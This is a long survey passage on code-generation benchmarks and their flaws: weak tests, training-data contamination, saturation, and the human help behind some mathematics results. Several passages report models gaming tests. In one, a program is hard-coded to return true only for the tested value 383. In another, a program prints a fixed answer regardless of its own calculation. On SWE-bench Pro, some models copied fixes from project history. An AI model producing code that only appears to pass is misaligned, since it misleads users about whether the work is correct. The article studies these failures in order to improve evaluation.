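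These results depend as much on the participants as on the model. In one conversation, the task was to check whether a list contains duplicates. The model's program compared every item with every item, including itself, so it always found a match. The participant supplied the fix in English, telling the model to start the second loop at `i + 1`. The printed conversation also includes a report of which tests had failed and what they expected, which was hidden from the model but apparently visible to the participant. Someone without those tests would first have to notice that the program was wrong.

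### Which problems went wrong

Larger models wrote fewer programs that crashed, and even the smallest model wrote valid Python about 80 percent of the time. For the largest model, more than 63 percent of the failures were programs that ran but gave the wrong result. Without the tests, these would be silent errors, which produce a plausible answer and no error message.

To see what made problems hard, the team read hand-checked problems on which most attempts had failed. One common difficulty was satisfying several conditions at once. One problem asked for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The string 10001 has three 0s and two 1s, a difference of 1, but the stretch 000 within it gives a difference of 3. The model counted the digits correctly but never checked the shorter stretches. Codex had similar trouble with chains of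 simple text operations.

In other cases, the model solved a more common problem than the one in the prompt. When asked for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, it returned the largest digit, which for 4, 9 and 2 is 9 instead of 942. When asked to reverse only the vowels in a word, it found the vowels. Austin and colleagues call the more common problem a sibling, and the mistakes "linguistic off-by-one" errors, because a small change in wording makes a large change in meaning. They attribute the first error to the model relying on keywords familiar from the many online exercises about finding the largest number in a list.

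In another case the model calculated a maximum when the problem asked for a maximum difference. For the numbers 3, 10 and 4, that gives 10 instead of 7. This kind of error can be hard to spot because the wrong answer looks plausible. Scientists run into a related problem when a model writes the textbook formula instead of the one they specified.

The models also struggled with specialised mathematics, such as Eulerian numbers, and sometimes wrote only the outline of a program. The paper doesn't report how often each kind of mistake occurred, so the examples don't show which weakness matters most.

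### Predicting what a program returns

The same team tested whether the largest model could predict a program's output, given its code and an input. The programs were the reference solutions from MBPP, and the prompts contained different combinations of the code, the description and two examples of correct results. The model's prediction had to match the real output exactly.

| Information in the prompt | Correct predictions |
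|---|---|
| Code | 16.4% |
| Two examples | 27.2% |
| Description and two examples | 28.6% |
| Code and two examples | 28.8% |

The code determines the output completely, so it should have been the most useful information. Yet adding it to the two examples raised the score by less than two points, and the model did better with the examples alone than with the code alone. It seems to have guessed from the pattern of the examples instead of following the program. When it saw only the code and had to predict two outputs correctly, it succeeded 8.6 percent of the time. Fine-tuning raised the 16.4 percent to 20.8 but gave no improvement when the prompt contained examples. The paper acknowledges that the test was slightly unfair, because the model was never trained on a large set of program runs.

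Asking a model to explain its code was no more reliable. In one word problem, John has 4 apples, 7 oranges and 3 pears and loses 2 oranges. Google's model wrote a correct program, which gives 12. Austin and colleagues then asked it for a step-by-step explanation and printed three of the replies. Two were fine, but the third counted 4 oranges instead of 7 and got 9.

An agent can run the program instead of guessing its output, but the run doesn't show whether the program does what the user meant.

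### What neither dataset requires

A program can get full marks on MBPP and MathQA-Python without doing any of the following:

- Reading a data file, or dealing with missing values and inconsistent columns. The inputs are already in the question or the test.
- Drawing a plot. The tests check returned values, and Google told the crowdworkers not to print anything.
- Choosing a numerical method or a step size, and checking that the result has settled down. The word problems reduce to a few steps of exact arithmetic.
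- Keeping track of units and conventions. The walkers' answer is 7, with no "pm".
- Fitting into an existing project. Each MBPP function has to work on its own, and half of the reference solutions have five lines or fewer.
- Being readable. A program with meaningless variable names, like the `t0` and `t1` in the walkers' program, scores the same as a clear one.
- Noticing that a question is incomplete and asking about it. In the main experiments the model had to answer straight away, and the editors tried to remove ambiguous questions.

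## How far can a high score on short programming puzzles be trusted?

A high score on HumanEval or MBPP is good evidence that a model can write short, standard functions. The exact figure is less reliable because some wrong programs pass the tests and some models trained on data that contained the problems. The best models now solve nearly all the problems, so their scores barely distinguish them.

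### Wrong programs that pass

Task 11 of MBPP is to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. The three tests remove `l` from `hello`, `a` from `abcda` and `P` from `PHP`. The character occurs exactly twice in each, so a program that deletes every occurrence also passes. All the solutions from Google's best model deleted every occurrence, which turns `hellolloll` into `heoo` instead of `helollol`.

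To estimate how often this happens, Austin and colleagues wrote tougher tests for 50 MBPP problems. The model had solved 33 of the 50 under the original tests and solved 29 under the tougher ones, and their 12 percent estimate comes from that loss of four out of 33. With so few problems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 28 percent. A problem still counted as solved if any attempt passed the tougher tests, so the share of individual programs that were wrong may have been higher.

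In another problem, the function had to recognise Woodall numbers, which have the form n × 2ⁿ − 1 (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on). The prompt included the three tests, only one of which used a Woodall number, 383. The model wrote a program that returns true for 383 and false for everything else, which passes all three tests but is wrong for 7. Austin and colleagues considered such cases rare because extra tests in the prompt had hardly raised the model's score.

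In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) strengthened the tests for all of HumanEval. Their software, EvalPlus, first gives ChatGPT the reference solution and some sample inputs and has it write about 30 difficult new inputs. It then changes these slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce up to a thousand more. It runs the candidate program and the reference solution on every input and compares the results. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem, compared with 9.6 in the original by the team's count.

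One HumanEval problem asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program sorts the common elements and then converts the result to a set, a Python type that does not keep its items in order. The original tests missed the mistake because Python happens to return small numbers such as 2, 3 and 4 in the right order. When both lists are 6, 8, 1, the program returns 8, 1, 6.

The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the 26 models solved with one attempt.

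| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% |

Judging by GPT-4's score, about 20 of the 145 programs that passed the original tests were wrong. ChatGPT had been level with or ahead of the two CodeLlama models, which anyone can download, but it finished behind both on the new tests. GPT-4's fall of 12.2 percentage points is the largest in the table. The paper's abstract gives a maximum fall of 19.3 percent for a single attempt, measured as a share of the original score.

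The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues also made a reduced set with 16 tests per problem, partly by keeping inputs that had exposed errors in other models' programs. GPT-4 scored 78.0 percent on it, close to its score on the full set.

The team also found 18 defects in HumanEval's own reference solutions, equal to 11 percent of the problems. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One reference solution, which checks whether a date is valid, is missing a pair of brackets. Because Python evaluates `and` before `or`, the program applies the limit for 30-day months to every month and rejects 31 December 1999. None of the original tests caught this. Tests generated from that solution would have marked correct programs wrong, so the team rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before generating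 new tests.

Adding tests doesn't clarify a vague problem description. If a description doesn't mention negative numbers, a program that fails on them may not be wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote explicit conditions on the allowed inputs for 83 of the 164 problems. GPT-4 stayed well ahead of the other models on the tougher tests, so the original scores were too high but still gave some indication of which models were better.

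### Problems from the training data

Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers, so its high score is weak evidence that it can solve new problems.

Austin and colleagues at Google checked whether MBPP's reference solutions had leaked into their training data by searching it for lines of those solutions. Only 32 of the 974 solutions, or 3.3 percent, had more than half their lines in any one document. The search counted only exact matches, so it would have missed a copy with different variable names. The training data also contained little source code, which is where solutions are most likely to appear.

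Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public collections of training data, the Pile and the Stack. They compared the text of each reference solution with the collected code at every position and scored the similarity. They then used a plagiarism detector, which looks at the structure of code and ignores names, to compare each solution with its 500 closest matches. They counted a solution as seen if either method gave a perfect match.

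| Benchmark | Solutions found in the Pile | Solutions found in the Stack |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3.6% | 20.8% |
| HumanEval | 12.2% | 18.9% |

The makers of the Stack had already tried to remove both benchmarks from it by matching text.

StarCoderBase, an open model trained on the Stack, solved 71.2 percent of the 104 MBPP problems whose solutions were in its training data and 33.8 percent of the others. Easy problems tend to have short, common solutions, so Riddell and colleagues checked whether the seen problems were easier by looking at CodeGen-NL, which had trained on the Pile instead. It solved 19.6 percent of MBPP overall but only 11.5 percent of those 104 problems. They were harder than average for a model that had mostly not seen their solutions, which is good evidence that exposure helped StarCoderBase. The same comparison isn't possible on HumanEval, because 16 of its 20 problems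 with solutions in the Pile also have them in the Stack.

The search reported some false matches and missed some real ones. It reported a perfect match between a function that counts positive numbers and one that counts numbers that are zero or negative. It also looked for only one solution per problem, in only part of each collection, so it will have missed other matches. A model can also fail on a problem after seeing similar solutions in training. Code similar to the solution for the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on appeared at least ten times in StarCoderBase's training data, but the model wrote a program that adds up every number below n.

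After 2021, copies of the benchmarks spread. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) found every HumanEval prompt on GitHub at least 43 times. These copies can't have affected the original Codex, whose training data is older than HumanEval's publication, but later models may have trained on them.

Answers can also reach a model indirectly. Many developers train on problems and solutions written by another model, and some of these closely resemble benchmark problems. Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere fine-tuned one of the company's models on a popular collection of this kind of data. The model's score rose by 9 percent on HumanEval and 2 percent on MBPP but did not change on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems the team wrote for the study. The gains could come from leaked answers or from practice at one type of question.

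Every model scored much lower on LBPP than on HumanEval. Mistral Large fell from 92 to 50 percent, and from first place to fifth among 28 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 88 to 64 percent but rose from third place to first. The lower scores are poor evidence of contamination, because the team asked for problems that a strong model could not solve. The changes in rank are more suggestive, although scores on the two benchmarks were still strongly correlated.

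Estimates of a benchmark's contamination depend on what counts as a match and on whose training data is searched, and many companies do not disclose theirs. *MHPP* (2024), which introduces a harder set of Python problems, used a leakage-detection tool that flagged 65.4 percent of MBPP's test problems, while the other searches flagged 3.3 to 20.8 percent.

### Nearly perfect scores

According to Matton and colleagues, every major announcement of a model with advanced coding ability in 2023 and 2024 included a score on HumanEval, MBPP or both. By 2025, these benchmarks left little room to measure improvement. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, gave six models one attempt at each problem. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 2 of HumanEval's 164 problems and 11 of MBPP's 378. All six models solved 113 of the HumanEval problems and 318 of the MBPP problems.

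When the best scores are this close to 100 percent, a benchmark can't show whether a newer model is better, a problem called saturation. The software section of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, is organised around three other benchmarks: SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and Vibe Code Bench.

The puzzles are still useful for testing weaker models. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of how to train language models, lists both among its benchmarks. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 46.0 and 71.2 percent on the harder MBPP+.

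Stronger models still often fail other kinds of coding tests. On *DevBench* (2026), which tests code completion in six programming languages, no model solved more than 44 percent of the tasks with one attempt at each.

Sharifloo and colleagues also examined the 114 problems, out of 865, that all six of their models failed. One came from HumanEval, two from MBPP, 35 from LiveCodeBench (a collection of recent contest problems), and 76 from the hardest part of BigCodeBench, where programs must use outside software libraries. They expected the models to fail on problems with complicated solutions, but this was clearly true only for LiveCodeBench.

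They sorted the failures into four patterns and put some problems under more than one:

- A flawed or incomplete method (67 problems). In a sales forecasting task, the models processed the data and fitted a regression correctly but did not handle trends that change direction.
- Solving the wrong problem (45). The one HumanEval problem that every model failed asks whether a string of square brackets contains one pair nested inside another. The models treated it as the familiar exercise of checking whether brackets balance, and their programs could return true before the outer pair had closed.
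- Wrong formatting (42), such as printing a number without the quotation marks that the tests required.
- Unusual cases (29). One task was to convert all the files in a folder, and every model's program ignored the subfolders.

The second pattern resembles the "linguistic off-by-one" errors that Austin and colleagues described in 2021, so it has outlasted several generations of models.

Some failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark. In BigCodeBench, a task might not specify the column names of an output file, although its tests require particular ones. Llama 3.3, one of the weaker models on the other benchmarks, solved 47 of the 148 hard BigCodeBench tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 39. In a task involving a range of network addresses, Claude's program skipped the two reserved addresses, as Python programmers normally do. Llama's program went through every address, as the prompt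 literally asked, and passed.

### Fixing real software

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, uses real repairs instead of invented puzzles. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 public Python projects on GitHub. For each task, the system receives an issue, which is a bug report or feature request posted on GitHub, and has to change the project's code as it stood before the fix. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The system can't see any of the tests, so it can't copy expected answers as Google's model did with 383. It also has to find the relevant code among many files, which the puzzles don't require. SWE-bench Science uses the same approach for scientific software.

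Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issue description was vague or the tests accepted only one particular solution. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. It released these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure in announcements of new models.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The leading score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent, about 82 tasks. OpenAI chose these tasks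 because they were hard, so that rate doesn't apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark, but the 82 faulty ones make up 16 percent of the total.

In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details missing from the issue. For example, the tests for one task in Pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features that the issue didn't describe. One task in SymPy, a package for symbolic mathematics, comes from a change that fixed three issues. The tests check all three, but the system is given only one.

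Tests like these make scores too low, unlike the weak tests in HumanEval and MBPP, which make them too high. SciCode, a benchmark of research problems, had the same fault. OpenAI also found contamination, which makes scores too high. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

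OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task, with up to 15 attempts to draw out details. Each model could reproduce at least some of the original fixes or issue texts. Given a short hint and the identifier of a task from Astropy, an astronomy package, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function and quoted a code comment word for word. GPT-5 had the correct answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

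OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as a replacement, and later in 2026 withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers picked weak tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

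In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that rankings should come with a record of audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks.

Another approach replaces pass-or-fail tests with more detailed marking. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers wrote criteria for whether they would accept a change. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8. The score is a weighted total of the criteria, with zero for any change that fails an essential one, so these figures are not the share of tasks solved. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in the results of such tests.

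### Disguising the code

Chen, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) tried to measure how much SWE-bench scores depend on memorization. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, they changed the appearance of the projects without changing what the code did. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions (Django's `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code within files and rewrote the part near the bug. After reordering or rewriting code, they ran the tests to check that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

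| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

The Gemini model was tested on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its 14.4-point drop probably overstates the effect on the full set. Renaming caused most of the drop for the other three models. On its own it lowered their scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most two.

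Misleading names would also slow down a human programmer, so the disguise might have made the tasks harder. To test this, Chen, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) with or without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation only weakly, because if the disguise had cut the score by the same proportion as on the older tasks, the model would have solved only four or five fewer, which could be hard to tell from chance.

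A model's familiarity with a well-known project is a legitimate advantage, and it helps a scientist who works with NumPy or Astropy. It would help much less with a laboratory's private analysis code, which is unlikely to be in any model's training data. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions to reach a fix with the original names and 217 to reach the same fix with disguised names.

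## How did the early Codex and Copilot do on library, mathematics and plotting tasks?

While the original Codex was still available, several groups tested it on work closer to a scientist's, such as using numerical libraries, answering university mathematics questions and drawing plots. Researchers ran similar tests on Copilot, including one in which programmers used it for a plotting task. Scores on library tasks were lower than on HumanEval and MBPP. The mathematics scores were much higher, but they depended partly on people or software that already had the answers.

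### Copilot on LeetCode

Copilot was harder to test than Codex because it had no API, so testers had to request suggestions by hand in an editor. Siroš, Singelée and Preneel (2024), in *GitHub Copilot*, automated this with a script. It took 1,760 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, and pasted each description above an empty function. It then requested suggestions from Copilot (version 1.79.10634 of the editor extension) and submitted every one to LeetCode, which ran its own hidden tests. The team made more than 50,000 submissions in four programming languages over two months.

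A problem counted as solved if any of Copilot's suggestions passed all the tests. Copilot offered about nine suggestions per problem in Java and C++ and about six in Python, so the scores reflect several attempts per problem.

| Language | Problems with no suggestion | Solved, where Copilot made a suggestion | Solved, out of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 5 | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| C++ | 7 | 74.5% | 74.2% |
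| Python | 469 | 69.0% | 50.5% |
| Rust | 246 | 66.9% | 57.5% |

(These percentages follow from the paper's counts. The percentages it prints are one to five points lower.)

The Python result surprised the team, since Python had been the most popular language on GitHub for years. Copilot produced nothing in five tries for 469 Python problems. When it did respond, it made fewer suggestions, so it had fewer chances to be right. Rust is newer and has less public code to learn from, which probably explains some of its lower score.

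Copilot doesn't always rank its best suggestion first. On a problem about reversing a number's digits twice, its first two C++ suggestions passed only 38 of 129 tests, while the next three passed them all.

The study also found that Copilot's correct programs were more efficient than the average human submission to LeetCode. But people post LeetCode solutions on GitHub, so contamination of the training data may explain some of Copilot's success.

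Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues (2022), in *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer*, compared Copilot with students on assignments from a Python course. The students' programs were correct more often, but Copilot's faulty programs were easier to repair. Copilot also struggled to combine several methods in one solution, much as Codex had struggled with chains of text operations. The team concluded that Copilot could help experts but might harm projects run by novices, who may not notice its mistakes.

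### A thousand questions about libraries

Scientists who program in Python rely heavily on libraries, which HumanEval and MBPP hardly test. *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of 1,000 problems built from questions on StackOverflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help. The problems cover seven libraries: NumPy for arrays, Pandas for tables, SciPy for numerical methods, Matplotlib for plots, Scikit-learn for machine learning, and TensorFlow and PyTorch for neural networks.

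Five of the paper's authors spent about 1,200 hours choosing popular questions, rewriting them to be clear enough to test, and writing the tests. The average problem has 140 words and may include the user's failed code, an error message or an example of the desired result. The average reference solution has only 3.6 lines, so most of the difficulty is in understanding the request and knowing the library.

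Because the questions were public, Codex might have seen them in training. To find out how much this mattered, the team tested the strongest Codex model, `code-davinci-002`, on 20 problems from a popular set of NumPy exercises that people had copied thousands of times on GitHub. Codex was right 72.5 percent of the time on the original problems, 50.8 percent after the team reworded them, and 23.6 percent after the team made small changes to what the problems asked for. In 36 percent of the cases with a changed requirement, it still gave the answer to the original problem.

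One exercise asks for the position of the 100th element in a 6 × 7 × 8 array. Python counts from zero, so the solution is `np.unravel_index(99, (6,7,8))`, which gives (1, 5, 3). The altered version asks for the 99th element, so the correct code uses 98 and gives (1, 5, 2). A model that has memorised the old solution will write 99, which looks right because 99 is also the number in the new question.

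The team therefore changed many of the DS-1000 problems. The final set has 451 original questions, 152 reworded ones, 235 with a changed requirement and 162 that are deliberately harder. Codex scored 3.4 percentage points lower on the reworded problems than on the originals, and 9.0 points lower on those with a changed requirement. These drops are much smaller than on the NumPy exercises, probably because people had copied the StackOverflow answers less often. On the harder versions, the score fell from 46.8 to 21.0 percent.

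### Testing results and library use

DS-1000 runs each program on an average of 1.6 test cases and compares its results with the correct ones, allowing for rounding where necessary. Some tasks have no single correct result, such as generating random numbers that follow a log-uniform distribution, in which the logarithms of the numbers are evenly spread. For this task, DS-1000 draws 10,000 numbers with the candidate program and 10,000 with the reference solution, and uses a statistical test to check that the two samples have similar distributions.

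About a fifth of the problems also restrict how the program may get its result. For example, one user wanted to remove the diagonal from a sparse matrix, which saves memory by storing only the non-zero entries. A program could get the correct result by converting the matrix to an ordinary array, deleting the diagonal and converting it back, but for a matrix with 100,000 rows and columns the ordinary array would take 80 GB. The benchmark rejects programs that do this. Other problems forbid loops where the library has a faster operation.

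The team checked the marking by reading 2,800 Codex programs. They found that 1.8 percent of the programs that passed were wrong and 0.5 percent of those that failed were right.

Many of the original Matplotlib questions included an example figure, which the models of the time couldn't read, so the team replaced them with short written instructions, averaging 21 words, such as "Plot y over x and show blue dashed grid lines". A program passes if its image is identical to the reference image. If not, the test checks the plot's settings in Matplotlib for the features the problem asked for. In this example, it checks that grid lines exist and what colour they are. A passing plot can therefore still have overlapping labels or an unreadable scale.

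### What Codex scored on DS-1000

The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct, estimated from 40 samples per problem. `code-cushman-001` was the first model behind Copilot.

| Library | Problems | `code-cushman-001`, completion | `code-davinci-002`, completion | `code-davinci-002`, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | 155 | 40.7% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Scikit-learn | 115 | 18.0% | 44.8% | 53.7% |
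| NumPy | 220 | 21.8% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| PyTorch | 68 | 12.4% | 41.8% | 47.7% |
| TensorFlow | 45 | 12.2% | 39.3% | 53.4% |
| SciPy | 106 | 11.3% | 31.8% | 34.8% |
| Pandas | 291 | 7.9% | 26.5% | 30.1% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 18.1% | 39.2% | 43.3% |

In completion mode, the model sees only what comes before the missing code, while in insertion mode it also sees the code that comes after. A later line such as `print(result)` shows that the answer must be in a variable called `result`. The completion prompts included this information before the gap, but Codex still did better in insertion mode. Matplotlib problems have no code after the gap, so their scores are the same in both modes.

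Codex did best on Matplotlib, but this is weak evidence that it was good at scientific figures, because the instructions were short and the tests checked only a few features. Its scores on SciPy and Pandas matter more for data analysis, and in completion mode it got more than two-thirds of those problems wrong.

In one NumPy problem, a user wanted to remove zeros and adjacent repeats from a list, so that 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3, 3, 3 would become 1, 2, 1, 3. The user explained that `np.unique` wouldn't work because it removes every repeated value and keeps the zero. Codex still answered with `np.unique(a)`, which runs without an error but returns 0, 1, 2, 3. The correct solution takes several steps, and Codex seems to have copied the one function that the question mentioned.

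### Did the puzzles predict these results?

*StarCoder* describes HumanEval and MBPP as "simple programming puzzles" that don't represent the code most programmers write. It reports that performance on these benchmarks does not always correlate with performance on DS-1000, as Lai and colleagues had already found.

Copilot's first model scored higher than the open model StarCoderBase on HumanEval (33.5 to 30.4 percent) but lower on DS-1000 (18.1 to 23.8 percent). Another open model, CodeGen-Mono, nearly matched StarCoderBase on HumanEval (29.3 percent) but scored only about half as much on DS-1000 (11.7 percent). (The paper's own example has CodeGen-Mono ahead of the other models on both sets of puzzles, but its results table contradicts this.) The puzzles identified the best model in the comparison, since `code-davinci-002` led on all three benchmarks, but they were less useful for choosing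 among models with similar scores.

### Turning mathematics questions into programs

Language models of 2021 were poor at arithmetic, so Drori and Verma (2021), in *Solving Linear Algebra by Program Synthesis*, asked Codex to write programs that would calculate the answers. They took 30 questions from the textbook for a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) course and 30 from Columbia University homework. They reported that Codex's programs answered all 60 correctly, while GPT-3, a text-only model, answered none correctly.

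The perfect score came after a person reworded each question for which a program gave the wrong answer, trying again until the answer was right. Drori and Verma measured how similar the final prompts were to the originals, using a language model's numerical representation of each text. The median similarity was 90 percent for the Columbia questions and 80 percent for the MIT ones, so they concluded that only minor changes were needed.

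However, a slightly reworded question can include most of the mathematics. One Columbia question asks for the coordinates of the vector (2, 1) in a basis made up of (2, −1/2) and (1, 1). A student has to know that this means solving 2x + y = 2 and −0.5x + y = 1, but the final prompt gave Codex both equations and told it to solve them with SymPy. For another question, about the null space of a matrix, the prompt told Codex which SciPy function to use and which part of its output held the answer.

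Plots also took several rounds, and someone had to look at each one and recognize what was missing. One textbook question involves drawing the projection of one vector onto another. Codex's first program left out the projection. After the question was reworded to ask for it, Codex calculated it correctly, but the projection was the zero vector, which has no length and didn't show up in the plot. A further request for a marker at that point produced a clear figure.

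For each question, the paper prints the program and the correct solution, but at least five of the 30 Columbia programs do not produce the correct solution.

| Question | Correct answer | What the printed program does |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the matrix [1, 2; −2, −3] to the fourth power | [−7, −8; 8, 9] | Raises each entry separately and gives [1, 16; 16, 81] |
| Find the dimension of a matrix's left null space | 3 | Prints the matrix's rank, which is 1 |
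| Split a matrix into two triangular matrices | One entry is 10.5 | Stores that entry as a whole number, 10 |
| Find a projection matrix | A 2 × 2 matrix | Prints a list of three numbers |
| Find the least-squares solution of three equations in two unknowns | −3 and 5 | Stops with an error, because the function it calls needs as many equations as unknowns |

Four of the five programs run without errors, but the first and third print a matrix of the right size with wrong numbers. The appendix may not show the programs that produced the final answers, or the marking may have been too generous. Either way, the claim of perfect accuracy is doubtful.

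### From 71 to 81 percent

*A neural network solves, explains, and generates university math problems* (Drori, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is a larger study with less human involvement. It used a sample of 25 questions from each of seven university courses, including calculus, differential equations, probability and linear algebra, and 90 questions from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. It excluded questions that included an image or asked for a proof.

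For each question, software added a few standard words, such as "write a program" or "using SymPy", and sent the result to `code-davinci-002`. Without being shown any solved examples, the model answered 71 percent of the course questions correctly. GPT-3, which answered in text, got about 18 percent right.

When Codex got a question wrong, the software found the most similar question already solved in the same course, put that question and its program at the start of the prompt, and tried again. If the answer was still wrong, it added the next most similar question, up to a total of five. This raised the score to 81 percent. People edited the remaining 19 percent of the questions by hand, for example by removing references to film characters or breaking up long sentences. Some of these questions needed a plot, and a person kept prompting Codex until the figure was clear.

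### Davis's objections

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called the system impressive but thought the paper greatly overstated what it did. His most serious objection in *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (Davis, 2022) concerns the increase from 71 to 81 percent. Davis could not see how the software detected that an attempt had failed, and suspected that it was checking the recorded answer. If so, the results with examples should be discarded or read with a strong caveat.

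The published method supports this suspicion. Drori and colleagues write that they add another example if the code "does not output the correct answer", which requires knowing the answer. The software could therefore try up to six programs per question and stop when one was right, much as in pass@6 scoring. The 71 percent does not depend on this step, so it is the better estimate of what Codex could do by itself.

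Davis also pointed out that SymPy, a library written by people, did the mathematics. Codex had to translate English into the right SymPy calls, which Davis considered a very difficult problem in itself. This ability is useful to scientists, but the tasks test translation and knowledge of a library, much as DS-1000 does.

Some answers that counted as correct were not what the question had asked for. One question says to describe the graph of

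$$f(x,y) = 10 - \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$$

and the system produced a three-dimensional plot. Davis thought the question called for a sentence, such as that the graph is a cone with its tip at (0, 0, 10), opening downwards. Any plotting program can draw the surface, but recognising it as a cone takes some understanding. Another question asks for a derivative "using the definition of a derivative", which means working through a limit. Codex ignored the phrase and called SymPy's differentiation function.

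Codex correctly answered that the alternating series 1 − 1/4 + 1/9 − … converges, but its program hadn't worked this out. The program used SymPy to compute a limit, ignored the result and ended with the fixed text "The series converges," so it would have given the same answer for a series that diverges. The solved example in the prompt had the same fault. Yes-or-no questions are especially vulnerable to this, because a program with no valid reasoning can be right half the time.

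Davis also found the automatic explanations unhelpful, since they mostly restated the code line by line. In the derivative example, the explanation lists importing SymPy, creating a symbol, creating a function and printing the derivative. Drori and colleagues seem not to have published a reply to any of these points. Their preprint does acknowledge that the system could not handle questions in the form of images, questions that need proofs, or calculations too large for a computer to finish.

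### Programmers with and without Copilot

These experiments mainly measured whether the program gave the right answer. Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, looked instead at whether Copilot helped people finish tasks. They observed 24 participants, who each worked both with and without Copilot. According to Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, the three Python tasks were editing a CSV file (a table stored as plain text), collecting data from a website and plotting a graph. *Let's Talk Usability* notes that participants still had IntelliSense, an ordinary autocomplete tool, when working without Copilot.

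*Expectation vs. Experience* reports that Copilot did not necessarily make people faster or more successful, but most of them preferred it for everyday programming. They liked having a starting point and not having to search the web. However, they had trouble understanding, editing and debugging its code, which made them much less effective at solving the tasks.

With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in speed. It does show that users can like a coding assistant without becoming measurably better at the task, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that the code is right. The tasks were also fairly easy. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues point out that the tasks mostly involved using libraries and took less problem-solving than typical programming exercises. Even so, participants found it hard to read and repair code they hadn't written.

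## How do AI-written plots fare when marked like a physics student's?

DS-1000's tests could confirm that a plot had grid lines, but not that a physicist would find it clear or correct. In *A comparison of human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 performance*, Yeadon, Peach and Testrow (2024), three physicists at Durham University in England, marked plots the way a physics department does. They noted that benchmarks such as MBPP and MathQA-Python had already explored coding ability, and chose to study a practical course instead. They mixed AI-written plots with students' coursework and marked them all without knowing who had made each one. Students averaged about 91 percent, and the best AI set-up averaged 81.1 percent.

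The study tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, not the Codex model, which OpenAI had already withdrawn.

### Fourteen plots from a physics course

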